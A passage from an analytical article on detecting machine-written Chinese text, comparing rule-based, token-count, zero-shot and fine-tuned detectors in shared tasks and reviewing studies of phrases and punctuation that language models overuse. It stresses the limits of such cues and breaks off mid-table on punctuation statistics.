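CommonPhrase looks for phrases that language models often use. The paper does not list them, so readers can judge the rule only by its score.

SentenceSegment checks for long chains of clauses separated by commas, which Wang and colleagues treat as a sign of human writing. The sentence 他推开门，看见桌上放着一封信，没拆，转身又走了 ("He pushed open the door, saw a letter on the table, didn't open it, turned and left again"), for example, has four clauses separated by three commas.

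CommonToken counts how often each token occurs in the human and the machine training texts, rather than relying on a hand-written list. It splits the texts into tokens with the tokeniser of GLM-4-9B, a Chinese model. To classify a new text, it counts how many tokens are more typical of each side and chooses the side with more. If 57 of 100 tokens were more typical of the machine texts, for example, it would label the text machine-generated. CommonToken is a very simple supervised detector because it learns from labelled examples, although Wang and colleagues class it as training-free because it trains no neural network.

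The table compares these five with two zero-shot detectors, the best single fine-tuned model and the full ensemble. Both zero-shot detectors used a pair of Qwen2.5-7B models. The fine-tuned model is Qwen2.5-7B trained on short excerpts.

| Detector | Overall | Normal | Mixed | Paraphrased | Perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecialToken | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.334 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| ConsecutivePunctuation | 0.338 | 0.337 | 0.340 | 0.340 | 0.340 |
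| CommonPhrase | 0.530 | 0.593 | 0.512 | 0.631 | 0.533 |
| SentenceSegment | 0.590 | 0.592 | 0.623 | 0.636 | 0.639 |
| CommonToken | 0.733 | 0.717 | 0.596 | 0.876 | 0.758 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.830 | 0.939 | 0.640 | 0.714 | 0.436 |
| Binoculars | 0.832 | 0.989 | 0.483 | 0.378 | 0.344 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen (short texts) | 0.957 | 0.961 | 0.906 | 0.936 | 0.961 |
| EnsemJudge | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.987 | 0.999 |

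### What a score of 0.338 means

ConsecutivePunctuation scored barely above 0.333, the score for always giving the same answer. The small difference reflects how often it gave the other answer.

The rule labels a text "human" if it contains repeated punctuation and "machine" if it doesn't. Suppose there are n human texts and n machine texts, and repeated punctuation appears in h of the human texts and none of the machine texts.

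1. For the human class, precision is 1 and recall is h / n, so F1 is 2h / (n + h).
2. For the machine class, the rule labels 2n − h texts "machine" and is right about n of them. Recall is 1, and F1 is 2n / (3n − h).
3. Macro-F1 is the average of the two, h / (n + h) + n / (3n − h).

With n = 5,500, the formula gives 0.3333 for h = 0 and about 0.338 for h = 22. If every hit was correct, the rule matched about 22 of the 5,500 human texts (0.4%) and raised accuracy from 50% to 50.2%.

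The same calculation for each condition gives six hits among the 2,000 normal human stories, three in each of the mixed, paraphrased and perturbed conditions, three each at 256 and 512 characters, one at 128 and none at 64, for a total of 22. The organisers altered only the machine texts in the mixed, paraphrased and perturbed conditions, so those three conditions share the same 500 human stories, and the rule must have found the same three each time. All 22 hits therefore come from six stories.

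The published score is 0.3377 to four decimal places, while 22 correct hits would give 0.3378. One wrong hit in the mixed condition would account for the difference. The machine texts there contain passages by people, so even that hit could have been on punctuation written by a person. A more likely explanation is that the mixed condition has 501 texts labelled human and 499 labelled machine. That would also explain how SpecialToken could score 0.3338 there and 0.3333 everywhere else without any hits.

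Six correct hits out of six is weak evidence of high precision. A rule that was right only 61% of the time would still be right six times in a row in about one of every 20 attempts.

### Precision and coverage

Wang and colleagues call their rules mostly ad hoc but say they can be highly effective, and often decisive, when the relevant patterns are present. This is a claim about precision, but macro-F1 also depends on coverage, the share of texts on which a rule fires. A rule that is right every time it fires could still score close to 0.333 if it almost never fires. The ConsecutivePunctuation result is consistent with the claim but rests on six stories. SpecialToken apparently never fired on the test, so its score can't be used to judge its precision.

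CommonPhrase shows why macro-F1 alone can't settle the question. Its overall score of 0.530 fits two very different rules:

| | Machine texts flagged | Human texts flagged | Precision | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare but reliable | about 21% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.530 |
| Frequent but unreliable | 50% | 44% | 0.53 | 0.530 |

A flag from the first rule would be strong evidence that a machine wrote the text, but a flag from the second would be almost no evidence, since that rule flags human texts nearly as often as machine ones. The paper reports neither precision nor coverage, but CommonPhrase's score drops towards 0.333 as texts get shorter, reaching 0.381 at 64 characters. A detector that does no worse than chance can score that low only if it gives nearly all texts the same answer. So CommonPhrase probably rarely flags short texts, though its precision remains unknown.

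Even a perfectly precise rule helps an ensemble only when the other detectors would have been wrong. EnsemJudge's scores imply about 86 errors in 11,000 texts. About 63 were in texts of 64 or 128 characters, where the ConsecutivePunctuation rule fired once. The rule fired three times in texts of 512 characters, where the ensemble made no errors.

### How much weight the ensemble gave each cue

EnsemJudge combines 18 detectors by weighted vote. Each detector votes +1 for machine or −1 for human, and the system labels the text machine-generated if the weighted sum is zero or more. Wang and colleagues grouped the training texts by features such as length and predictability, then chose the weights that maximised the detection score for each group, which produced four sets of weights.

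| Detector | Extremely short | Short | Medium | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecialToken | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ConsecutivePunctuation | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| CommonPhrase | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| SentenceSegment | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| CommonToken | 10 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Binoculars | 60 | 40 | 40 | 75 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen | 0 | 40 | 100 | 400 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen (short texts) | 400 | 400 | 90 | 60 |
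| All 18 detectors | 770 | 790 | 525 | 1,130 |

SpecialToken has no weight in the vote on any kind of text. For general texts, the other three rules together have 30 of the 1,130 points, or 2.7%, while one fine-tuned model has 400. For extremely short texts, the model with 400 points outweighs all the other detectors combined. Only an extra signal, worth up to 250 points, can reverse its result. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, provides this signal by using a few examples to classify whether a text looks like it was translated into another language and back.

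This voting scheme is a poor fit for a rule that rarely fires. Each detector must count for one side or the other, so ConsecutivePunctuation adds 10 points to the machine side for every text without repeated marks. That is nearly every text, whether or not it contains any evidence. When the rule fires, its contribution changes from +10 to −10, and this 20-point shift changes the answer only if the other votes are almost tied.

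The design also included a final step that could act on an especially distinctive feature, such as a double line break, regardless of the vote. Wang and colleagues found that they could safely omit this step when the voting was good enough, so their evidence doesn't show that such rules are often decisive. They also warned that someone could cause errors by planting the feature, for instance by adding blank lines to a human text. The 2026 winner by Bao and colleagues, which shares several authors with EnsemJudge, keeps word statistics as auxiliary votes and uses a few narrow text rules as final corrections.

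### The missing line breaks

SpecialToken's score is surprising because Wang and colleagues single out the double line break as a distinctive sign of machine text. They don't report how many training texts contained one. They say their methods performed about as well on the final test as on an evaluation set they built from the organisers' data. If that includes SpecialToken, the rule was already of little use on the evaluation set, perhaps because few of the machine texts contained the break.

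The paper doesn't explain why the rule failed, so any explanation is an inference. The simplest is that the test texts contain no double line breaks. DeepSeek-V3 may have written its stories without them, since a short story needs no headings or lists, whereas a model may divide a review or news report into blocks. Or someone may have removed the blank lines while preparing the files. Another possibility is that the program searched for a different line-break string from the one in the files. Cutting the texts can't be the whole explanation, because the rule also scored 0.333 on the uncut stories.

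The organisers have released the test set with its labels, so searching each class for double line breaks would show which explanation is right. Whatever the cause, the cue disappeared when the genre, the generator and possibly the file preparation changed. A school that relied on this cue would also lose it if students pasted chatbot answers into a form that removes blank lines.

The change of genre may also have lowered ConsecutivePunctuation's coverage. Restaurant reviews make up a third of the training data, and reviewers often use several exclamation marks in a row, which story writers and editors are less likely to do. The rule's coverage of 0.4% is therefore specific to stories, and it might be considerably higher on reviews or social media posts.

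### Short texts

All of these detectors except SpecialToken scored lower on the shortest texts than on the longest.

| Detector | 64 characters | 128 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecialToken | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| ConsecutivePunctuation | 0.333 | 0.336 | 0.340 | 0.340 |
| CommonPhrase | 0.381 | 0.402 | 0.432 | 0.468 |
| SentenceSegment | 0.486 | 0.537 | 0.563 | 0.624 |
| CommonToken | 0.688 | 0.707 | 0.761 | 0.774 |
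| Binoculars | 0.836 | 0.888 | 0.935 | 0.980 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen | 0.454 | 0.844 | 0.989 | 1.000 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen (short texts) | 0.947 | 0.970 | 0.979 | 0.987 |
| EnsemJudge | 0.959 | 0.978 | 0.994 | 1.000 |

Longer texts have more room for stock phrases. If CommonPhrase never flagged a human text, its scores imply that it found a phrase in about 4.5% of machine texts at 64 characters, 6.5% at 128, 10% at 256, 13.5% at 512, and 29% for the uncut stories of the normal condition. If it did flag some human texts, it must have flagged more machine texts than this to reach the same scores.

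SentenceSegment can measure clauses per sentence in any text, but a 64-character excerpt may contain only one or two sentences. A single long series of clauses joined by commas, or a cut in the middle of a sentence, can then determine the result.

CommonToken works better on short texts because every token contributes to its score. At 64 characters it scored 0.688, more than the ordinary fine-tuned versions of Chinese BERT (0.462), Chinese RoBERTa (0.557), Qwen (0.454) and GLM (0.340). Those four models are far larger and more elaborate, but they were trained on full-length texts and didn't adapt to short ones. When Wang and colleagues trained versions on short texts, RoBERTa reached 0.775 and Qwen 0.947. A token count is therefore a useful fallback when no detector has been trained for the length in question, although Binoculars, with thresholds set for different lengths, did even better.

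### Altered texts

Translating machine texts into English and back reduced Binoculars' score from 0.989 to 0.378, close to the score for always giving the same answer. If Binoculars flagged no human stories in this condition, it caught only about 4% of the machine ones. CommonToken scored 0.876. The best zero-shot method, Fast-DetectGPT with two Qwen models, scored 0.714, so CommonToken led it by 0.162, about a third of its lead over Binoculars.

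A plausible reason is that translation software replaces many of the words a scoring model would have predicted, which makes the text look less like a language model's. CommonToken checks only which tokens are present, not their order or how well each one fits its context, and a translation can leave much of the general vocabulary intact.

CommonToken did better on the translated texts than on the normal ones, where it scored 0.717. Some of this difference comes from the choice of stories, since the normal condition uses 2,000 pairs and the others use only the last 500. SentenceSegment's rise from 0.592 in the normal condition to 0.639 in the perturbed one gives a rough idea of this effect, because replacing a few characters should leave nearly all the commas in place. But on the same 500 pairs, CommonToken scored only 0.758 when the texts were perturbed and 0.774 when they were cut to 512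 characters, so translation itself seems to have made the machine texts easier for it to recognise.

The organisers translated only the machine stories, so any trace of translation software was a reliable sign of the "machine" label. CommonToken may have recognised translated vocabulary as much as a language model's vocabulary. The test doesn't show how CommonToken would label a human-written story that had been translated into English and back.

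The perturbed condition has the same imbalance, because only the machine texts contain the substitute characters. Each substitute is improbable in its context, and a few of them can make a whole text look unpredictable. Binoculars scored 0.344, the score it would get by catching about 1% of the machine texts and flagging no human ones. The best zero-shot result was 0.549, from Fast-DetectGPT using GLM. SentenceSegment, a rule about commas, scored higher at 0.639, and CommonToken scored 0.758. Replacing fewer than 5% of the characters affects few of the tokens that CommonToken counts and almost none of the commas.

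CommonToken was much less useful on mixed texts, where it scored 0.596, below SentenceSegment's 0.623, presumably because the inserted human passages added human-typical tokens to the count. The fine-tuned Qwen scored 0.997 on mixed texts, 0.959 on paraphrased ones and 0.999 on perturbed ones. A team that can fine-tune a large model therefore gains little from counting tokens in texts of ordinary length, and the weights in EnsemJudge reflect this.

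### A second measure of surface vocabulary

Jin, Ashrafi and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Encoder vs. Decoder*, tested a somewhat richer word-based detector, fastText, on the same task. Several of them were on the team that finished sixth in the competition. The program learns a list of numbers for each word and each pair of neighbouring words, averages these lists over the text and uses the average to classify it. Apart from the pairs, it ignores word order. Jieba, the dictionary-based program, divided the texts into words. The researchers compared fastText with fine-tuned Chinese BERT and RoBERTa models and with Qwen2.5-7B.

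| Detector | Accuracy on development set | Accuracy on test set | Human test texts wrongly flagged | Machine test texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fastText | 92.4% | 83.5% | 16.5% | 16.5% |
| Chinese BERT | 90.4% | 79.3% | 14.7% | 26.7% |
| Chinese RoBERTa | 94.8% | 76.3% | 6.6% | 40.8% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | not reported | 95.9% | 7.9% | 0.3% |

FastText lost less accuracy than BERT or RoBERTa when moved from reviews, news and abstracts to stories. Jin and colleagues conclude that distinguishing human from machine text in Chinese may rely heavily on vocabulary patterns, at least for current generators. The change of genre strengthens this conclusion, because words about restaurants or research methods help little with stories. FastText probably relied on general vocabulary that carried over, such as connecting words and common descriptive expressions.

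FastText's macro-F1 on the test is also 0.835, about 0.10 above CommonToken's. Both learned only from the task's training texts. FastText can give more weight to words that separate the classes strongly, and it uses pairs of words, while CommonToken apparently gives every token equal weight. The two programs also divide the text differently, so the comparison doesn't show which of these differences matters most.

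Neither result justifies using word counts to judge individual writers. FastText wrongly flagged about one in six human texts as machine-generated, and even the fine-tuned Qwen model, which was far more accurate, wrongly flagged about one in 13.

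## Which Chinese words and phrases do language models overuse, and does counting them help?

CommonToken and fastText could partly separate human-written from machine-written Chinese by vocabulary alone, but their scores don't show which words distinguished the two. Popular candidates for overused expressions include 首先 ("first"), 总之 ("in short") and the pattern 不是…而是 ("not … but"). Researchers have published counts for only some of them.

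### ChatGPT's Chinese in early 2023

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison of human and machine Chinese in *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?* They built the Human ChatGPT Comparison Corpus (HC3) by giving ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, questions that people had already answered. The Chinese half has 12,853 questions on subjects such as computing, medicine, finance, psychology and law, with 22,259 human answers and 17,522 from ChatGPT.

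Volunteers who browsed the answers reported that ChatGPT tends to define the main concept, explain it step by step and finish with a summary. They also noticed expressions such as "firstly", "secondly", "finally" and "in general", which in Chinese are usually 首先, 其次, 最后 and 总的来说. These are the volunteers' impressions, and Guo and colleagues published no counts of the expressions.

They did measure vocabulary, using a figure they call density:

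density = 100 × V / (L × N)

Here V is the number of different words in all the answers, L is the average number of words per answer, and N is the number of answers. Density was 5.75 for people and 3.05 for ChatGPT. Longer collections of text have lower density because common words recur, and ChatGPT's answers were longer on average. But people also had higher density on encyclopaedia and psychology questions, where their answers were longer than ChatGPT's.

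A second study, *A Comparative Study of Language between Artificial Intelligence and Human* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), measured 159 features in 6,586 answers from the general-knowledge part of HC3. Its results on vocabulary are less clear. People used more varied words by most measures, but ChatGPT scored slightly higher (6.10 against 6.02) on one that divides the number of different words by the square root of the answer's length. Differences in grammar were larger.

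| Feature | Human | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions, share of all words | 1.3% | 3.6% |
| Prepositions | 2.9% | 4.3% |
| Adverbs | 11.1% | 8.1% |
| Modal particles | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| Second-person pronouns | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| One-syllable words | 48.3% | 37.9% |
| Words of four or more syllables | 2.7% | 4.7% |
| Coordinate phrases per sentence | 0.25 | 0.73 |

People used modal particles about five times as often as ChatGPT did. These are short words such as 吧 and 呢 that soften a suggestion or give a question its tone. ChatGPT often used 包括 ("including") to introduce a coordinate phrase, which is a string of parallel items. For example, it described a language school whose methods included lectures, role play, group discussion and individual tutoring.

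ChatGPT and people also differed in how often they used each word for "and". ChatGPT used 和 2.8 times as often as people and the more bookish 与 1.7 times as often. People used the regional, conversational alternatives more, with 同 appearing about ten times as often as in ChatGPT's text and 跟 about six times as often.

ChatGPT used five times as many logical connectives of choice, such as 或者 ("or"), as people did, but only about a quarter as many connectives of sequence. Sequence is the category closest to 首先 and 其次, so the count doesn't support the volunteers' impression. But it doesn't rule the impression out either, because Zhu and colleagues report only a total for the category, which could include everyday words such as 就 ("then").

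Much of this contrast is between formal and casual writing. The human answers came from the web, where people write much as they speak, while ChatGPT wrote more formally. A lawyer or civil servant would probably also use more 与 and fewer particles than someone posting on a forum. Zhu and colleagues' best classifier correctly classified 97.3% of a held-out fifth of the answers, but those answers came from the same source and generator as its training texts.

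Guo and colleagues found that detectors performed only slightly worse without telltale phrases. They listed phrases typical of ChatGPT, such as "I'm sorry to hear that", and of people, such as "My view is", and deleted every sentence containing one. A fine-tuned Chinese RoBERTa scored an F1 of 0.988 when trained and tested on the original answers and 0.981 when trained and tested on the edited ones. The F1 of a simpler detector, based on how highly a language model ranks each token among its predictions, fell from 0.896 to 0.865.

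Deleting the phrases even improved one result. Guo and colleagues trained RoBERTa on full answers and tested it on single sentences. It scored 0.836 when trained on the original texts and 0.910 when trained on the stripped ones. The detector trained on the original texts had probably learned to rely on the phrases, which don't appear in most single sentences.

### "Not X but Y" in five models from 2026

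The best-measured phrase in current models is 不是…而是. *Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) compared five commercial models' answers to 1,061 Chinese prompts with human essays, exam answers, forum replies and role-played dialogue.

| Source | Uses per 10,000 Chinese characters | Compared with people | Answers with at least one use |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 8.68 | 9.2 times | 23.5% |
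| Qwen3.8 Flash | 6.75 | 7.2 times | 34.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.59 | 4.9 times | 31.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.41 | 3.6 times | 17.0% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 2.38 | 2.5 times | 11.8% |
| People | 0.94 | 1 | not reported |

All five models used the pattern more than people did. The size of the gap is less certain, because the human texts contain only 38 uses and respond to different prompts. If uses occur independently, a count of 38 is compatible with a true average of about 27 to 52. At the upper end, GLM's rate would be only about 1.8 times the human rate.

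Even a large ratio is a poor test when few texts are machine-written, as in the earlier example of 50 among 1,000 essays. Suppose that DeepSeek wrote those 50 and that each essay has 1,000 characters. If DeepSeek and the human writers used the pattern at the rates in the table, and its uses were spread randomly, it would appear in about 58% of the machine essays and 9% of the human ones. That is 29 machine essays and 85 human ones, so about three out of four essays with the pattern would be by people.

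Reading each use of "not X but Y" in context adds some information. Peng and colleagues asked whether the text gave any reason to consider X, and whether rejecting it added anything. For example, "The bottleneck is not the CPU but the disk" is useful if someone has just said that a faster CPU didn't help. By this test, 52.8% of 307 uses by models were correct but unnecessary, compared with 33.3% of 33 uses by people. A language model assigned these labels, and the researchers reviewed only those for the models' texts. The judgement is also difficult. Two people with training in linguistics sorted 100 cases into useful, unnecessary and wrong, and agreed on 77.

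The overuse of "not X but Y" seems to come from the later stages of training. Peng and colleagues tested 12 saved versions of smaller open models, and ten used the pattern fewer than 0.5 times per 10,000 characters, about half the human rate or less. In all five model families, the rate rose after developers fine-tuned the models on example answers. In the two families with a further version, it rose again after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Three of five reward models, which score answers during training, also tended to score "not X but Y" higher than "Y, not X", even where the contrast was unnecessary.

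Peng and colleagues say that their method is not meant for deciding who wrote a text. They warn that others could misread the frequencies as evidence against human writers, who also use the pattern.

### Phrases that nobody has counted properly

Evidence on other phrases in current models is thin. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, reviewed research and public complaints up to 1 October 2026. They found a post on the social network Xiaohongshu whose writer accused ChatGPT of overusing contrasts and the Chinese words for "even" and "however", but did not say which ChatGPT model. On the social network Weibo, one user complained about needless contrasts, and another replied, in effect, that people write them too and that readers should judge whole passages.

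Only the 2023 study has a count relevant to "however". Connectives of contrast had a rate of 0.008 in the human answers and 0.007 in ChatGPT's, which is practically no difference. This is weak evidence about a model from 2026, but it gives no reason to put "however" on a list of overused words.

The closest measure of four-character idioms (chengyu) is the share of words with four or more syllables. ChatGPT's share was higher, at 4.7% against 2.7%, but these words also include technical terms and foreign names, so the difference doesn't show whether ChatGPT used more idioms.

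Doubao, ByteDance's model family, is the largest gap in the evidence. Peng and colleagues did not test it, and Wu and colleagues' review found no comparable study of phrases in Doubao's September 2026 Pro version. One reviewer found a presentation generated by an earlier version less recognisably machine-made than usual, but had asked for short sentences and no promotional language.

Two studies compared broader word choice in text by people and by models, including DeepSeek and Qwen. In *Research on AI-generated Chinese text detection method based on deep learning*, Su, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that academic abstracts by DeepSeek R1, Qwen 2.5 and Microsoft's Phi-4 were more repetitive in their word choice than abstracts by people. In *Evaluation and Analysis on Humor Generation Ability and Feature of LLMs*, Jiang and Ying (2025) found that punchlines by GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and two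 Qwen models used common words more often than punchlines by people and had fewer new internet expressions.

### Turning counts into a score

A program can learn its own list of phrases from labelled texts and weigh each one by how strongly it favours either side. The usual weight is a log-odds score, which takes four steps to calculate:

1. Count every n-gram, meaning every run of n neighbouring characters or words, in the human and in the machine training texts.
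2. Add a small number to each count. This is called smoothing, and it prevents a probability of zero for an n-gram that happens to be missing from one side.
3. Divide by the totals to get the probability of each n-gram g on each side, p(g | machine) and p(g | human).
4. For a new text, take the logarithm of the ratio for each n-gram and average the results.

score = (1/|G|) × Σ log [p(g | machine) / p(g | human)]

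G is the collection of n-grams found in the text, and |G| is how many there are. A positive score means the text's phrases are more typical of machines.

The counts in this example are invented. Each side has 9,000 phrases, drawn from a list of 1,000 different ones. Adding 1 to every count brings each side's total to 10,000.

| Phrase | Machine count | Human count | Probabilities after smoothing | Log of the ratio |
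|---|---|---|---|---|
| 首先 ("first") | 59 | 19 | 0.0060 and 0.0020 | +1.10 |
| 总之 ("in short") | 39 | 9 | 0.0040 and 0.0010 | +1.39 |
| 说实话 ("to be honest") | 0 | 9 | 0.0001 and 0.0010 | −2.30 |

A text with only the first two phrases scores (1.10 + 1.39) / 2, or +1.24, and looks machine-written. Adding one 说实话 reduces the score to +0.06, which is almost neutral.

The result can depend heavily on the smoothing. If the program adds 0.1 instead of 1, the logarithm for 说实话 falls to −4.51, and the text with all three phrases scores −0.64 and looks human. This choice affects rare phrases most, so a reliable list needs many examples of each phrase.

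Averaging makes long and short texts comparable, but it hides how much evidence there is. A text with two machine-typical phrases and a text with 200 can have the same score. The method also treats overlapping n-grams as separate evidence, although 不是 ("not") and 不是因为 ("not because") often come from the same place in a sentence. It improves on CommonToken's simple count by giving more weight to a phrase ten times as common in one kind of text than to one only slightly more common.

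### How EVIL-Detect used lexical scores

The 2026 edition of the Chinese shared task, which asks systems to classify text as human, machine or refined, is a test of this method. The training texts were news and academic writing, with machine versions from GPT-4, ChatGLM, Baichuan and the Qwen family. The organisers took the test texts from the Chinese part of DetectRL-X and chose them to differ from the training data, possibly in subject, generator and generation method.

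Bao and colleagues built their winning system, EVIL-Detect, around the idea that refined text lies between human and machine text. Its main component, EditLens, is a fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B model that estimates how much a language model has edited a text. In training, human texts had a target of 0 and machine texts a target of 1. The target for a refined text was its distance from the human original, calculated from the character n-grams they share.

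As a simplified example of how this distance is calculated, suppose a model changes 我很高兴 ("I'm very happy") to 我十分高兴, which means the same thing but is slightly more formal.

- The versions share the characters 我, 高 and 兴. Cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical counts and 0 for no overlap, is 0.67.
- Of the two-character strings, they share only 高兴, and the similarity is 0.29.
- If two-character strings count twice as much as single characters, the weighted average is 0.42 and the distance is 0.58.

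Bao and colleagues used strings of one to seven characters and gave the longer ones more weight. Calculating the distance requires the original, which a detector doesn't have for a new text, so the trained model estimates the distance from the edited text alone.

EVIL-Detect then applies two pairs of thresholds to the EditLens score. Each pair divides the scale into human, refined and machine. If both pairs give the same label, the system keeps it. Otherwise, it chooses a label using other evidence, including nine yes-or-no votes on whether a machine wrote the whole text.

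| The two labels | How the system decides |
|---|---|
| Human or refined | A second edit model, which compares meaning rather than characters, estimates the degree of rewriting. The votes play no part. |
| Refined or machine | Enough votes for "machine" make the label machine. Otherwise it is refined. |
| Human or machine | If the second edit model gives a low score, the label is human. Otherwise enough votes make it machine, and too few make it refined. |

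Four of the nine votes are lexical. One checks whether the text has few human-typical n-grams, and another whether it has many machine-typical ones. The other two use log-odds scores, one comparing human texts with machine texts alone and the other comparing them with machine and refined texts together. Of the remaining votes, two come from edit-extent models and three from EchoPrompt, a zero-shot method that compares how likely a text is under a chat model and under that model's base model.

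The most common dispute the lexical votes can settle is whether a text is refined or machine-written, but their evidence is indirect because both log-odds scores measure only distance from human writing. The scores can help only if refined text keeps some of its human author's phrases. All four votes also come from the same phrase counts, so they will often be right or wrong together.

On the first test phase, the components performed very differently:

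| Component | Macro-F1 | F1, human | F1, machine | F1, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best lexical classifier | 0.554 | 0.659 | 0.504 | 0.498 |
| Best zero-shot strategy | 0.633 | 0.643 | 0.784 | 0.471 |
| EditLens | 0.849 | 0.907 | 0.865 | 0.777 |
| Full system | 0.891 | 0.908 | 0.927 | 0.839 |

The phrase counts carried over to unfamiliar texts to some extent, scoring 0.554, well above the 0.333 expected from random guessing among three equal classes. A fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B that had to write out the label scored only 0.169, about the same as always giving one answer. But counting phrases was far less accurate than estimating the extent of editing.

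Combining the evidence improved the results mainly by reducing confusion between machine and refined texts. On the second test phase, EditLens alone scored 0.841 and the full system scored 0.889. Machine texts mislabelled as refined fell from 59 to 30, and refined texts mislabelled as machine fell from 58 to 28. The F1 score for human texts fell from 0.914 to 0.904.

The votes probably account for much of this improvement, since they decide between machine and refined when the thresholds disagree. But Bao and colleagues didn't test the system without its lexical votes, so the other five votes could be responsible for most or all of the gain.

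### Leftover code and rewriting notes

After the vote, EVIL-Detect applies a few rules that label a text machine-generated if it contains raw web-page code, such as tags for a block or a link, fragments of script, or unfinished sequences of tags. Bao and colleagues added these rules because they had found such code in training texts written by Baichuan, ChatGLM and GPT-4.

This cue may reflect the dataset more than machine writing in general. Human-written text can contain the same code if it was carelessly copied from a web page or comes from a tutorial on building websites. The rule is reliable only if the human half of a collection contains no such code.

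The third rule looks for notes that introduce a rewritten or polished version, such as 以下是润色后的版本 ("here is the polished version"). It changes a human label to refined but leaves a machine label unchanged. That exception makes sense in a benchmark that still counts machine text as machine-written after a model polishes it. Such a note is much stronger evidence than a stock phrase because it describes what happened to the text, but it is also easy to delete. Bao and colleagues report no separate score for the rules, so we don't know how much of the improvement came from them.

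### Why a phrase list goes out of date

The same expression can be common in one genre and rare in another. In Peng and colleagues' human-written texts, 不是…而是 ("not… but…") appeared 13 times in about 100,000 characters of general answers, twice in a similar amount of professional writing and never in the role-played dialogue. A threshold based on the dialogue would therefore make ordinary essays look machine-generated.

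Even the direction of a difference can change between sets of texts. In the 2023 question-and-answer texts, people's words were more common than ChatGPT's by nearly every measure. In Jiang and Ying's jokes, the models used the more common words. The two sets differ in both model and genre, but a rule that treats common words as a sign of machine writing would have failed on the question-and-answer texts. The survey *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (2025) also cautions that machine writing may not have the same features in every language and genre.

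Prompts can also change which phrases a model overuses. Guo and colleagues collected most of their answers without special instructions, and warned that asking a model to write like Shakespeare, for example, could produce text their detectors miss.

Generators also differ from each other and change over time. Su and colleagues' detector caught every abstract by Phi-4, but its accuracy on those by Qwen 2.5 was 88.9%. Developers can also replace a model without changing its name. Xiaomi did this on 25 September 2026, installing a new version of MiMo-V2.6-Pro to reduce repeated actions. According to Wu and colleagues' review, some users found Anthropic's Opus 5.5 less formulaic than earlier models. These are individual impressions, but they concern the habits a phrase list would record.

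People may also adopt the phrases that language models overuse after reading them. Wu and colleagues note that words associated with language models have become more common in scholarly writing, and that any of direct generation, light editing or imitation could explain this. No study in their review measures imitation in Chinese. Peng and colleagues' human-written texts couldn't show a recent change because many come from older collections, including exam solutions from 2016 to 2020.

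Even a modest change in how people write would make the weaker cues less useful. GLM used 不是…而是 about 2.5 times as often as people did. If people began to use it twice as often and GLM's rate stayed the same, the ratio would fall to about 1.3, and the phrase would be almost no help in telling whether a person or GLM had written a text.

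## Does punctuation show who wrote a text or how the data were prepared?

Counting punctuation marks avoids one weakness of phrase lists, since models keep using commas even when the phrases they overuse change. But a difference in punctuation between human and machine texts may come from how researchers collected each set. There is little evidence on Chinese punctuation, and the best-controlled experiments are on Korean.

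### Punctuation in human Chinese prose

Dolina and colleagues counted the words between neighbouring punctuation marks in three novels: Ding Ling's *The Sun Shines over the Sanggan River* (1948), Liu Yi-Chang's *The Drunkard* (1962) and Gao Xingjian's *Soul Mountain* (1990).

They treat writing as a series of decisions. After each word, the writer either adds a mark or carries on. Their model, the discrete Weibull distribution, lets the chance of a mark change with the number of words since the last one:

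h(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^β − (k − 1)^β)

Here h(k) is the chance of a mark after the k-th word if there has been none so far, and p is the chance after the first word. The exponent β controls how the chance changes. If β is 1, it stays the same, and if β is above 1, it rises as the stretch gets longer. With p set at 5%, two values of β give very different results:

| Words since the last mark | Chance of a mark, β = 1.2 | Chance of a mark, β = 1.7 |
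|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 8% | 22% |
| 10 | 9% | 34% |

With β at 1.2, 44% of stretches would run past ten words without a mark. With β at 1.7, only 8% would.

In the three Chinese novels, β was between 1.5 and 1.9. Earlier studies of English books found values between 0.9 and 1.6, and the novels' English translations also had lower values than the originals. The chance of a punctuation mark therefore rises faster in the Chinese texts, though there are exceptions, such as a 311-word stretch in *Soul Mountain* without a mark. A punctuation threshold set on English would not suit these texts.

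Sentence lengths fitted the model less well and differed more between authors. Their β was 1.4 to 1.5 in two of the novels and about 1.0 in Ding Ling's. Dolina and colleagues point out that a writer can often end the same string of words with either a full stop or a comma. The language seems to limit how long a writer can go without any mark, while the choice of mark is more personal. A detector that relies on sentence length will therefore also respond to differences between human authors.

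Sentence lengths were also correlated over long distances in all three books, so long sentences tended to occur near other long ones. Sentence length can vary much less in a short excerpt than in the whole book. The three literary novels show how much human writers vary, but they can't establish what is normal for student essays or forum posts.

### Punctuation in machine-written Chinese

Su and colleagues' detector for Chinese combines RoBERTa with six statistics: the numbers of commas, full stops, semicolons, enumeration commas (、) and sentences, and how much sentence length varies (its standard deviation). They tested it on 4,000 human-written abstracts from CNKI, a Chinese academic database, and 12,000 written by three models. They then averaged the statistics by source and by the detector's answer. The fourth column of figures is the number of commas divided by the number of sentences.

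| Group | Commas | Full stops | Sentences | Commas per sentence | Standard deviation of sentence length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine, flagged | 18.0 | 10.7 | 10.9 | 1.65 | 18.1 |
| Machine, missed | 11.8 | 6.4 | 6.5 | 1.82 | 26.6 |
| Human, passed | 7.7 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 1.66 | 33.0 |
| Human, wrongly flagged | 10.1 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 1.67 | 26.0 |

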